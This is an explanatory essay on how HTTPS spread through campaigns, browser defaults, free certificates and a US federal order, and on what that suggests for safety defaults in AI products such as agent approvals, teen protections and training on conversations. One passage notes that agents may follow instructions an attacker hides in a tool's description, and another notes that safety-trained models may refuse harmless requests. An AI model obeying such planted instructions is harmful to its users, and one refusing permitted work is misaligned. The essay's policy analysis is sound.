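# How HTTPS became the web's default, and whether AI product safety defaults can change the same way

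## HTTPS, default settings and the comparison with AI

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. For most of the web's history, banks and shops used it for payment pages, and almost everybody else sent pages across the network as readable text. Then, within about a decade, HTTPS became the norm. By 2020 nearly all page visits in Google's Chrome browser ran over HTTPS, and since October 2026 Chrome has asked users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

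Some writers on AI safety see the web's switch to HTTPS as a precedent. AI companies also ship products with settings that many customers never change, and some of those settings affect how much harm the product can do, such as whether a program may delete files without asking. Billions of people moved to a safer setting on the web, and hardly any of them had to learn what it was. Whether AI products can change the same way depends on how the switch to HTTPS happened, and explaining that starts with what HTTPS does.

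### What HTTPS protects

A page sent over HTTP passes through machines that belong to neither the reader nor the site, such as a café's Wi-Fi router, the internet provider's equipment and the networks in between. Anyone who controls one of those machines can read the traffic, including passwords. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, list several ways to gain that control, including a rogue hotspot and direct access at an internet provider. Governments and network companies may already have it, and criminals can get it fairly easily.

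Someone who can read an HTTP page in transit can also change it, which is a more serious problem. *HTTPS by default* (2025), by Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, explains that when a user follows a link to an HTTP address, an attacker on the network can answer in place of the real site. The browser will load whatever the attacker sends, which may be malware or a copy of a login page. Software for doing this is easy to find, and attackers have used insecure HTTP to break into the devices of chosen targets. One HTTP request is enough for such an attack, even if the site immediately redirects to HTTPS, as many do. After the redirect, the user sees a secure page and has no way of knowing that the first request was unencrypted.

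HTTPS carries the same messages inside TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that protects them in three ways. Encryption scrambles the messages so that anyone who intercepts them can't read them. An integrity check lets each side detect whether a message was altered on the way. Authentication lets the browser verify that it has reached the site it requested. The other two protections depend on authentication, because they don't help a user who is connected to an impostor.

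Authentication relies on certificates. A certificate is a small file that contains the site's name, a period of validity and a public key, which the browser uses to confirm that the site holds the matching secret key. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue these files. When the browser connects to a site, it checks the certificate's signature against its list of trusted authorities and checks that the name matches the address. If any check fails, the browser warns the user; otherwise, it sets up the encrypted channel with the site. Before issuing the cheapest kind of certificate, an authority may do no more than email an address registered for the site and wait for a reply, according to Asghari and colleagues.

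A certificate is evidence only about a site's address, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a fraudulent site. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, lists other gaps: an observer on the network may still see the length of the messages and the name of the site, and HTTPS doesn't protect against attacks that exploit faults in the site's own pages. Few AI safeguards are as narrow as HTTPS, which deals with one well-understood class of attacker and works the same way for a bank and a recipe blog.

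### Who pays and who gains

Asghari and colleagues identify four parties in the HTTPS market: the website operator, the certificate authority, the browser maker and the user. They share the costs and benefits very unevenly.

A site's operator bears the expense and work of switching to HTTPS. Before free certificates existed, the operator had to buy one, and it also had to configure the server and repair any pages that broke. Breakage could reduce a site's revenue, because browsers refuse to load insecure scripts into a secure page and many sites earned their income from material that other companies embedded in their pages. Asghari and colleagues conclude that such sites had a strong incentive not to deploy HTTPS. The operator also got rather little in return. When someone at an airport steals a reader's password, the reader suffers, and usually nobody traces the theft to the site's choice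 of protocol.

Users benefit most from HTTPS but have the least control over whether a site uses it. They can't encrypt a connection to a server that doesn't offer encryption, and few would know to ask for it. Economists call this an externality because the party that makes the decision doesn't bear the harm. This explains much of why a technology with obvious benefits went mostly unused.

Certificate authorities earned money from the arrangement, and their failures also harmed other people. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so the whole system is only as secure as its weakest authority. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, created 531 false certificates, some for addresses belonging to Google, Facebook and the CIA. Browser makers remedied this by no longer trusting DigiNotar at all.

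That power over the list of trusted authorities sets the browser maker apart from the other parties. It pays almost nothing when a site upgrades, it benefits when its own users are safer, and it can set terms for everyone else. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives a recent example. From 15 March 2027, Google intends Chrome to stop trusting authorities that use a type of cryptographic key called P-256, and anyone visiting a site whose certificate depends on such an authority will see a full-page warning. The sites have a little over three months to find a replacement.

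### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS was available long before it became the web's default. The browser company Netscape developed the first version of its encryption in 1994, according to *Case Study #1*, a history by the Washington think tank New America. HTTPS had a published standard by 2000. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a paper that compares the internet's protocols with the new ones for AI agents, finds that HTTPS nevertheless remained mostly limited to financial transactions, where the card industry's rules required it. The certificates it required cost money, and researchers judged installing one too complex even for people who knew the field.

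Then adoption rose steeply, though how steeply depends on the measure. New America reports that HTTPS grew from 13% of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016. Thompson and colleagues report its share of navigations (visits to a page) in Chrome, which rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Because traffic and navigations are different measures, it would be wrong to draw one curve through all of these numbers.

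New America gives no unit for "traffic", but its 13% looks like a share of data volume. Felt and colleagues cite 2014 measurements from a residential internet provider in which HTTPS carried 13.8% of the downloaded data but 44.3% of the connections. The "over half" figure for late 2016 matches what Google (2016) reported for pages loaded in Chrome on desktop computers. If the first figure is a share of bytes and the second a share of pages, part of the fourfold rise in two years comes from the change in what was measured, and HTTPS grew fast but probably by less than fourfold.

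Even the share of page visits that use HTTPS depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who run the same search and read the same nine results. One opens each result in a new tab, while the other keeps pressing the back button. If the search engine uses HTTPS and the nine sites don't, 10% of the first person's page visits use HTTPS, compared with 50% of the second person's. Counting time spent on pages avoids this problem and gives a different figure. Google found that desktop users in 2016 spent two-thirds of their time on HTTPS pages.

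The measured share of HTTPS also depends on the browser. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, uses Firefox data, which levels off lower than Chrome's, at about 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States. Sources also differ on the starting point. ISRG's tenth-anniversary post says the worldwide share rose from below 30%, while Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, gives 39% of page loads when Let's Encrypt started.

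| What the measure counts | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Web traffic", unit not given | New America | 13% in 2014 | over half by end of 2016 |
| Page visits in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues | 30–45% in 2015 | 95–99% around 2020, then flat |
| Firefox connections worldwide | ISRG | below 30% | about 80% some five years later, then flat |
| Sites using HTTPS by default, from a list of about a million | Felt and colleagues | 5% in April 2016 | 10% in February 2017 |
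| Web data on one Japanese network link | Felt and colleagues | about 20% in early 2014 | about 40% in early 2017 |

In February 2017, most desktop browsing already ran over HTTPS, but only one in ten of the million listed sites used it by default. Among 100 of the most popular sites outside Google, the share was 44%. Visits, however, are concentrated on a few very large sites, such as Google and Facebook, which already used HTTPS by default. A safer default can therefore reach most users quickly if a few big companies adopt it, even if the great majority of suppliers do not. The same could easily happen with AI products.

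HTTPS use plateaued partly because much of the remaining HTTP in Chrome goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Thousands of households use the same private address, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Thompson and colleagues found that excluding those addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. The few per cent of public visits that still used HTTP had stopped shrinking, often because companies that could have switched without much difficulty had never got round to it. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced Google's response, which made Chrome ask every user by default before connecting over insecure HTTP.

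### Defaults, and four kinds of them in AI

A default is the setting a product uses when nobody has chosen another. The move to HTTPS involved two defaults, one set by websites and one by browsers. A website uses HTTPS by default when it redirects visitors who arrive over HTTP, which protects the visitors to that site. A browser uses HTTPS by default when it tries the secure connection first and warns the user if there isn't one, which puts pressure on every site at once to support HTTPS.

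Defaults matter because people leave them alone. Felt and colleagues give a small example in their methods section. They relied on usage statistics from Firefox and Chrome. Firefox collected these from ordinary users only if they opted in, and 0.7% did. Chrome collected them unless users opted out, and a much larger share took part. The two browsers have different users, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but different preferences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

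A safety default in an AI product is a default that affects the risk of harm. There are four kinds. The most basic is how the model behaves without special instructions, such as how much detail it gives someone who asks about the lethal dose of a medicine. The second is what agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as write answers, may do without asking. For example, a coding agent can run a command that deletes files, or it can request approval first. The third is content and age filters. A chatbot has to treat an account of unknown age as either an adult's or a child's. The fourth is data use and outside connections, such as whether a company trains future models on a customer's conversations unless the customer objects.

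Only some of these closely resemble HTTPS. Approval before deletion can be switched on or off, and so can training on conversations. There is no such switch for a model's behaviour, which comes out of training and varies with the wording of the question. Reasonable people also disagree about what the right answer would have been. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, draws a related distinction between security and safety. A security flaw is in the software from the start, even if nobody has found it yet, whereas a safety hazard can emerge years after release as a model's uses and society's expectations change. By that distinction, HTTPS is clearly a matter of security.

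### The precedent and its limits

Sidhpurwala and colleagues think the AI industry's voluntary ethical guidelines have failed to deal with serious problems, and they look for cases in which the technology industry governed itself better. They find two: the spread of HTTPS by default, and the rapid uptake of digital signatures on software after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders tampered with a widely used product before it reached customers. In their view, the common link is easy tooling, with free certificates for HTTPS and simple signing tools such as Sigstore for software. The same thing might happen with AI safety tools as they mature and become better known.

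They then give the best objection to their own suggestion. Successful security campaigns tend to involve a defined set of practices that developers can adopt more or less separately from their main product. An online shop, for example, can turn on HTTPS without changing what it sells. In AI, making a model more capable may directly affect its safety, and making it safe may require limiting its capability, which the people in charge may refuse to do.

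This is a serious objection, but it needs two qualifications. First, HTTPS also involved such trade-offs. Encryption used to slow pages down, and New America counts the disappearance of that delay among the reasons for adoption. Because of the delay and the lost income from embedded content, engineers and suppliers had to do a fair amount of work before sites could use encryption without these drawbacks. Second, the objection applies more strongly to some AI defaults than to others. An agent that stops for approval gets less done in an hour, and a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may refuse some harmless ones. By contrast, leaving customers' conversations out of the training data doesn't worsen the model they are already using, although the company may lose something later.

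"Self-governance" is also a generous description of what happened, because one of the three developments that Bucknall and colleagues say made HTTPS widespread was a government order. Let's Encrypt began offering free and simple certificates, browsers changed their default behaviour and began to warn about insecure connections, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The underlying argument is that security introduced late has to compete with an insecure system that everyone already uses, and that whoever switches first bears the burden but gets most of the benefit only when others switch too. Each of the three developments made it easier to switch or harder not to.

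Their account draws on earlier studies, and they don't try to measure how much each cause contributed. Judging by the dates, something besides the three causes must have led the first large sites to switch. HTTPS already accounted for 30–45% of Chrome's page visits in 2015, but Let's Encrypt issued its first publicly trusted certificate only in September of that year, and Firefox and Chrome began warning about passwords on HTTP pages in early 2017. New America points to Chinese hacking and the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. The three causes fit the later spread to smaller sites much better. Felt and colleagues credit that growth to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that had added HTTPS.

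HTTPS is also the most successful case that Bucknall and colleagues examine, and a precedent picked at random from their set would probably be discouraging. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, became a standard in 1998 but serves only around half of internet users. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that turns site names into addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still in the single digits.

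For AI they concentrate on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Its specification requires that users explicitly consent to data access and to actions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this leaves the responsibility with users and with the developers of individual products, which is roughly where the web stood when people had to look for a padlock. They propose a counterpart to each cause:

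| What helped HTTPS | Proposed counterpart for agent protocols |
|---|---|
| Free, simple certificates | Free, automated scanning and certification of the servers that offer tools to agents |
| Browser warnings | Official software kits that alert the user when an agent connects to an unverified server |
| The US federal requirement | Large companies or government agencies requiring verification for critical servers |

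All of these concern outside connections, not how a model behaves or which content it filters, so even complete success would cover only one part of one of the four kinds of default.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They claim that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but not to have shown that it already has one. The internet's protocols were developed with public money over decades, while companies built the agent protocols in months. MCP had some 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. This faster growth leaves much less time to fix the agent protocols before everyone depends on them.

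The most important limit is technical. When Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates, HTTPS was a finished standard that had worked for years and only needed wider adoption. Many weaknesses of AI agents have no robust fix that free tools, warnings or mandates could spread. For example, an agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's description, and certifying the server's identity won't make the agent less likely to follow them. The models also change every few months, which can introduce new weaknesses or remove old ones.

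The comparison therefore has to take each mechanism separately, asking what made it work for HTTPS and whether that condition holds for AI. Browser warnings, for instance, depended on the browser's ability to tell at once whether a connection uses HTTPS, without exercising judgement or trusting the site's word. An AI counterpart needs something that a machine can check about as easily. Such a check seems feasible for a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files, but it is hard to see what the check would be for a rule that a chatbot must give sound advice to a distressed teenager.

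## Outside pressure: campaigns, scandals and government rules

The dates don't support crediting the switch to HTTPS to a single 2016 campaign, as popular accounts often do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, ran that campaign with support from browser developers. If one campaign could do that much, people who want safer AI defaults would have a cheap and proven method. The dates also help show what outside pressure did achieve.

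### The 2016 campaign

Nothing EFF started in 2016 fits the description well, but the closest match is a short video in which the comedian Baratunde Thurston explains why sites should switch to HTTPS. Laughing Squid's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Launches Campaign to Encrypt the Web* presented it as the start of a campaign. EFF's page for the video is undated, but an EFF newsletter announcing it also mentioned the president-elect, so it probably came out between November 2016 and January 2017. The video came too late to explain how HTTPS had reached about half of page loads.

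In its review of the year, EFF (2016) gave campaigners rather little credit for the growth of HTTPS. It credited news about surveillance, better server capacity, nudges from industry, government and browsers, and free certificates from Let's Encrypt. It also attributed a sizeable part of the growth to large hosting companies that turned on HTTPS for all their customers.

EFF had been pressing for HTTPS for years by then, and it dates its members' push on technology companies to 2010. In April 2011, it launched a campaign called HTTPS Now with another digital rights group, Access (Softpedia, 2011). According to EFF's announcement, people would install HTTPS Everywhere, EFF's browser add-on, and report which sites used encryption, while site operators would get instructions for switching. The "2016 campaign" looks like the late, visible end of about six years of work, and if campaigning moved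 the large companies, it did so earlier.

### Gmail, and an attack that HTTPS would not have stopped

Gmail was the first big service to switch everyone to HTTPS. On 16 June 2009, 38 researchers in computer science, security and privacy law sent Google's chief executive an open letter. Gmail already had a setting for permanent HTTPS, and the researchers wanted Google to turn it on for all users, with an opt-out for anyone who found it a burden. Failing that, they asked Google to at least move the setting up from the bottom of the Settings page (Zimmer, 2009, *Dear Google*).

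Google answered the same day. In *HTTPS security for web applications*, Whitten (2009) wrote that the company was worried about HTTPS making email slower, not about the cost of encryption. Google planned to move small samples of users to HTTPS and measure the effect. Unless the trial turned up problems, Google intended to make HTTPS the default, "hopefully for all Gmail users".

Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail on 12 January 2010, the same day it disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its systems, apparently to read the email of human rights activists. New America gives Chinese attacks as the reason for the switch, but the evidence for this is weaker than the shared date suggests. Google detected the attack in mid-December, according to its *A new approach to China*, six months after Whitten had published the plan. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, attributed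 the new default to several months of research into the trade-off between security and speed, and didn't mention the attack.

HTTPS also wouldn't have done much against the break-ins that Google described. Outsiders had been reading the accounts of dozens of activists, and Google (2010) thought they most likely got in through phishing or malware on the owners' computers, which encrypting the connection doesn't stop. The attack may well have determined the day of the announcement, but Google had already made most of the decision, and an open letter had at least made it public.

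### Firesheep and Facebook

The next pressure came from a piece of software. When someone logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every request so that the site recognises the user. In 2010 many popular sites encrypted only the login page, so later requests sent the cookie over a café's Wi-Fi in readable form. Anyone who copied it could act as the user without knowing the password.

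Security researchers had known this for years. On 24 October 2010, Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a Firefox add-on that let anyone on the same network take over accounts in this way (Prince, 2010, *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). They said they released it because companies had known about the problem and ignored it, although the remedy dated from 1994 (Butler and Gallagher, 2010, *Firesheep*). According to New America, Senator Chuck Schumer went to his local coffee shop to demonstrate the tool in public.

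Three months after Firesheep's release, Facebook offered its users HTTPS. Rice (2011) announced the option in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, stressing that it kept account activity private on public Wi-Fi, where Firesheep worked. But users had to turn it on in their account settings. Facebook didn't make HTTPS the default for everyone until July 2013, two and a half years later.

Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) explains why the change took so long. Setting up an encrypted connection in full takes two extra round trips between the browser and the server. For a user in Vancouver, a round trip to Facebook's data centre in Oregon took 20 milliseconds, so the set-up added 40, which nobody would notice. For a user in Jakarta, a round trip took 300 milliseconds, so the set-up added 600 to a connection that was often already slow. Facebook placed servers closer to its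 users and let returning browsers skip part of the set-up. Outside developers whose games and apps ran inside Facebook's pages also needed certificates, and Facebook gave them 150 days to get them. Some older phones didn't support HTTPS at all, so Facebook had to leave them on HTTP.

About 35% of users had turned the option on before Facebook began to move the rest. That is high for a security setting, but nearly two-thirds of users were still exposed to a tool that was easy to install. Facebook had offered the option within three months because it was embarrassed, but it couldn't make it the default until its engineers had made it work for users with the slowest connections.

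### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). New America argues that the resulting loss of confidence among foreign customers forced all of Google's competitors to follow Gmail. The dates when those competitors switched support only part of this claim.

| Service | HTTPS as an option | HTTPS by default |
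|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2008 (permanent setting) | January 2010 |
| Hotmail, later Outlook.com | 2010 | 2012 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | begun November 2012, announced as complete July 2013 |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

Gizmodo's *Yahoo Mail Is Switching to HTTPS* (2013) gives the Hotmail dates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook switches on secure browsing for all users* (2013) gives the start of Facebook's switch. Microsoft had therefore changed its default before Snowden's leaks became public, and Facebook had been making its switch for more than half a year by then.

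Yahoo is the only service in the table whose default came entirely after the disclosures, but the pressure on it began earlier. BetaNews' *Yahoo realizes it's the 21st century* (2013) recounts that EFF wrote to Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, in November 2012. Yahoo added HTTPS as an option within two months, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2013) reproduced a message in which Mayer told a journalist that "Twitter spoke and we listened". Yahoo announced the default only in October 2013, four months into the disclosures, and iTnews' *Yahoo encrypts email connections by default* linked the change to them. That link seems plausible, although by then Yahoo was also the last large email provider without HTTPS by default.

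The disclosures had a clearer effect on the encryption of traffic between data centres than on HTTPS. The NSA had tapped the private cables linking the data centres of companies such as Google and Yahoo. HTTPS gives no protection there because it covers only the connection between the user and the company, so companies that had finished with HTTPS then had to encrypt these internal links as well.

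### Grades for companies and newspapers

In its *Encrypt The Web Report*, first published in November 2013, EFF graded 18 companies on five practices, including HTTPS and encrypted links between data centres. The report's running corrections show that the number of companies with full marks rose from four to eight (EFF, 2013).

The score rose for several reasons, so the whole increase can't be credited to the web page. EFF gave credit for concrete plans as well as finished work, and some companies gained marks by reporting what they were already doing. Others made real changes. By March 2014 Twitter had begun to encrypt the email it sent to users, and by July Microsoft had kept several promises it made in December. But the scorecard appeared five months after the first Snowden documents, so these companies had two reasons to act at once, and it's impossible to tell from the dates how much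 each one mattered.

The evidence on newspapers is better because it includes some account of how the grades worked. On 15 December 2016 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists, launched Secure The News, a site that tested news outlets every day and graded their encryption from A to F. In *Introducing Secure The News*, the foundation also invited outlets with poor grades to pledge to switch to HTTPS within six months, and promised to show the pledge beside the grade. Of the first 104 sites, 75 got a D or an F.

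*Five years of Secure The News* reports that Freedom of the Press Foundation expected complaints, but technical staff at major outlets thanked it because they could show the grades to managers who had refused to pay for the work. One systems administrator wrote in to say his employer's grade was too high, because he wanted a failing grade to take to his bosses. In such cases the grade gave employees an argument for a change they already wanted, though it gave the organisation no new information.

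The effect of the grades is harder to judge. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How secure are news sites?* reports that the share of outlets with HTTPS by default rose from 22% to nearly 60% in under 18 months, and five years after the launch it had reached 98%. (The later report gives the starting share as 13%. The two reports also disagree about how many sites supported HTTPS at all. A change in the list of outlets can't explain that difference, so the counting method probably changed.) But an EFF article from early 2017 lists switches by *Wired*, BuzzFeed, TechCrunch and the *Guardian* that came before the grades existed. Five more outlets, including the *New York Times*, switched in January 2017, weeks after the launch. Moving a large news archive takes months, so most of them must have started before then. The browsers' password warnings also began in January. The foundation calls its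 project "only one factor", which seems right.

### The federal order

The US government's order is the cleanest test because it had a starting measurement, a deadline and a defined group of sites. The White House proposed it in March 2015 and finalized it in June. 18F's *The US government is moving to HTTPS everywhere* (2015) lists EFF, Google and Mozilla among those who commented on the proposal. The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard* required new federal sites to use HTTPS from launch and existing ones to use it by 31 December 2016, and a public dashboard tracked each agency's progress.

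The order covered every public page, whether or not its content was sensitive. The stated reason was that agencies would otherwise judge sensitivity inconsistently. An official who ran a site about national parks didn't have to decide whether a visitor's reading was private, and neither did anyone checking that the official had complied.

Softpedia's *US Federal Websites and Services to Ensure HTTPS Protection* reported that 31% of almost 1,200 federal sites supported HTTPS in March 2015. By early 2017, according to the EFF article, 70% of federal domains did, compared with about 33% of the million most popular websites. This comparison makes the order look somewhat more effective than it was, since most of those million sites are small and have no technical staff. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) found that 60% of the top 10,000 sites supported HTTPS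 in August 2017, so the government's lead over sites with comparable resources was modest. But the government had started from a low base, and agencies aren't known for overtaking technology companies. An order with a deadline and a public dashboard probably did speed up adoption, even though three in ten domains were late.

No such test exists for the web as a whole. Felt and colleagues show HTTPS use in Chrome rising fairly steadily from 2014 to early 2017, with weekly and holiday dips but no jump that could be traced to one campaign or scandal. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of traffic at an internet provider, found that in 2016 just 20 domains carried around 85% of the encrypted data, with Google and Facebook alone carrying about 65%. Campaigners could write to the chief executives of companies that size, but they could not realistically write to the owners of a million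 small sites. Mirian and colleagues find that cost and hosting arrangements mattered more for those sites.

Pressure of this kind has already changed several defaults in AI products.

### Microsoft Recall

The clearest case is Recall, a Windows feature that takes repeated snapshots of the user's screen and uses AI to make them searchable. Microsoft unveiled it in May 2024 for a new line of computers, and planned to leave it on unless the user went through a series of checkboxes to turn it off. Security researchers then showed how malware could steal the stored record, and the criticism spread to the mainstream press, as SecurityWeek reported. On 7 June, less than three weeks after the unveiling, Microsoft reversed the setting, promising in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Microsoft also added encryption and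 a check that the person opening the record was the user.

As with Firesheep, researchers had turned an abstract weakness into something a reporter could watch. Microsoft moved far faster than Facebook had, because Recall hadn't shipped and no customer depended on it. Leaving Recall off also required no new engineering, whereas Facebook had to do engineering work to make HTTPS the default.

Microsoft kept the new default. It withdrew Recall from the launch a few days later, as BetaNews' *Microsoft postpones Recall* (2024) reported, but when the feature reached the general public in April 2025, users had to opt in. Microsoft's support page *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still described it as off by default in July 2026.

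The default setting protects only the people who don't change it. A timeline by the blogger Voss records that in March 2026 a new version of the tool that had embarrassed Microsoft in 2024 could read data from the redesigned feature. Microsoft denied that this bypassed its protections. Public pressure had changed the default quickly, but the feature's security was still in dispute two years later.

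### Teenagers and chatbots

Protections for teenagers are harder to put in place, because a company has to work out which users are teenagers and then change how a model talks to them. The pressure to add these protections came mostly from lawsuits, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths.

| Company | Pressure | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Lawsuit by Megan Garcia, October 2024 | Separate, more restricted model for under-18s | about 7 weeks |
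| Character.AI | The same suit, joined by others | No open-ended chat for under-18s | about 13 months |
| Meta | Reuters report on its internal chatbot rules, August 2025 | Chatbots trained to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | about 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, August 2025 | Parental controls that a family must set up | about 5 weeks |
| OpenAI | The same suit | Automatic age estimate, with teenage settings if the user seems under 18 | about 5 months |

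Like Facebook, OpenAI first responded with an option and introduced a default later, but it did so in less time. The option helped only teenagers whose parents knew about it and whose families had linked their accounts. The default came when the company had a system for estimating age from how people use ChatGPT. Such a system mistakes some adults for children and some children for adults, and the misclassified adults have to prove their age.

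Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went furthest. It first tried to make conversations with teenagers safer, and a year later it stopped offering them. A ban is a much simpler default than a chatbot that behaves well with teenagers, and outsiders can check it more easily. Meta's change is far harder to check because it was made in a model's training, so a parent can't look up whether it is on.

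As with HTTPS, the timing makes it hard to tell which pressure caused the changes. Between the Reuters report and Meta's announcement, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued but only 16 days after California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. The lawsuits, the letters and the law all pushed for the same kind of change, and the companies had good reason to respond to all of them.

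### Defaults written into law

That Californian law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. Their operators must maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours of continuing conversation to take a break and that it isn't human, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and operators must report to the state annually from July 2027.

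The three-hour reminder resembles the federal HTTPS order because an inspector could test for compliance, in this case with a clock. "Reasonable measures" leave far more to argue about in court. The word "knows" also weakens the rule for minors, since an operator that never learns a user's age may owe that user less. The HTTPS order applied to a website whether or not its operator knew what was on its pages.

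The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is broader and has less to do with conversation. Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must supply their products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the secure-default duty applies from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities started on 11 September 2026.

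Among AI products, the act would most clearly apply to programs that people install, such as coding agents. A manufacturer would find it difficult to defend a default setting as secure if it let such a program run any command. The act is less certain to cover a chatbot that runs entirely on a company's website, because it covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to function. Because the act regulates cybersecurity, it does not cover what a chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old. It also leaves each manufacturer to choose the secure configuration based on its own risk assessment, whereas the HTTPS order specified the protocol.

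### Scorecards for AI companies

AI companies have scorecards too. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies on 33 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Most of the indicators concern how a company assesses risks, governs itself and shares information. A company could raise its grade considerably by publishing better documents, without changing any setting available to customers.

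The index gave Anthropic the top grade in the industry, partly because it didn't train its models on users' conversations. This was one of the few items in the index about a default, and the grade didn't keep Anthropic from changing it. Six weeks later, in August 2025, the company announced that it would start training on consumers' conversations unless they declined, and it showed existing users a notice with the switch already set to allow it.

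Secure The News had two advantages over the index. It tested one feature that every outlet could copy from its competitors, and it retested every day, so an employee who got the work approved could see the grade improve almost immediately. An index of AI defaults could work the same way if it covered only settings that a tester can observe from outside, such as whether a new account's conversations are used for training or whether a newly installed agent asks before it deletes a file.

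## Add-ons and optional secure modes

While campaigners pressed companies to make HTTPS the default, EFF also gave users a way to get it without waiting for that change. In June 2010 it released a test version of HTTPS Everywhere, a free Firefox add-on developed with the Tor Project, the nonprofit behind an anonymity network. Many sites already supported HTTPS but used it only when a browser requested it, and few people knew to type "https" in the address. The add-on made Firefox request HTTPS every time.

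### How HTTPS Everywhere worked

The add-on contained a list of rules for individual sites. Each rule listed the addresses it covered and specified how to change an insecure address into its secure equivalent. EFF used Wikipedia as an example, an awkward case because Wikipedia then kept its encrypted pages on a different domain.

If a reader clicked an HTTP link to en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Privacy, the add-on caught the request before the browser sent anything over the network and looked for a rule covering en.wikipedia.org. That rule changed the address to https://secure.wikimedia.org/wikipedia/en/wiki/Privacy, and the browser connected to that address instead. Someone listening on a café's Wi-Fi could still see which site the reader had contacted, but not which article they had opened.

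The add-on also prevented the insecure first request that a browser otherwise sends before a site can redirect it to HTTPS. EFF therefore wrote rules even for sites such as PayPal, which already required HTTPS on every page.

If the list had no rule for a site, the page loaded over HTTP, though a later version of the add-on had an optional setting that blocked insecure pages. The add-on could only turn on encryption that a site already offered. Sites with partial support caused more trouble. Facebook's chat didn't work over HTTPS at first, and Google's encrypted home page left out links to services, such as image search, that had no HTTPS version. Users who wanted these features back could turn off the rule for that site.

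In its early answers to users, EFF rejected the simpler approach of trying HTTPS on every site and falling back to HTTP when it failed. Some sites served different content over the two protocols, and some HTTPS addresses, such as Wikipedia's, were too irregular to guess. Falling back was also unsafe, because an attacker could block the HTTPS attempt and force the browser onto HTTP.

### Why EFF retired it

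By October 2012, EFF estimated that the add-on had more than 2.5 million users. EFF didn't track people, so it based the estimate on how often they installed a given version from its site. Well over two billion people were online by then, so roughly one in a thousand had the add-on.

EFF and a network of volunteers maintained the rules, and any change to a site could break its rule. When Wikipedia moved its encrypted pages to ordinary addresses, EFF had to send out a new rule. A site might also drop HTTPS, or keep it only for logged-in users, without telling EFF. A bad rule was arguably worse than a missing one, because the user saw a broken page on a site that worked for everybody else. When the list covered about 15,000 domains, EFF set up a public directory where site owners could look up the rules for their sites, and it planned to contact every owner directly.

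The list grew slowly. EFF's *Ruleset Statistics* counts 161,745 target addresses in March 2020, about 7% more than in October 2018. Meanwhile, Let's Encrypt was issuing certificates automatically, and by 2023 it had supplied them to 363 million websites, according to EFF. Volunteers can't describe hundreds of millions of sites by hand, so the list fell further behind as HTTPS became easier for site owners.

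In April 2021, EFF (2021) announced that it would replace its own rules with a list from DuckDuckGo, a search company. DuckDuckGo's software crawled the web continuously to find sites that supported HTTPS, and DuckDuckGo reported that the full list covered around 90% of clicks from its search results. Sites had also become more uniform, so fewer of them needed a hand-written rule. EFF also made the change because Google was about to limit how many rules a Chrome add-on could use.

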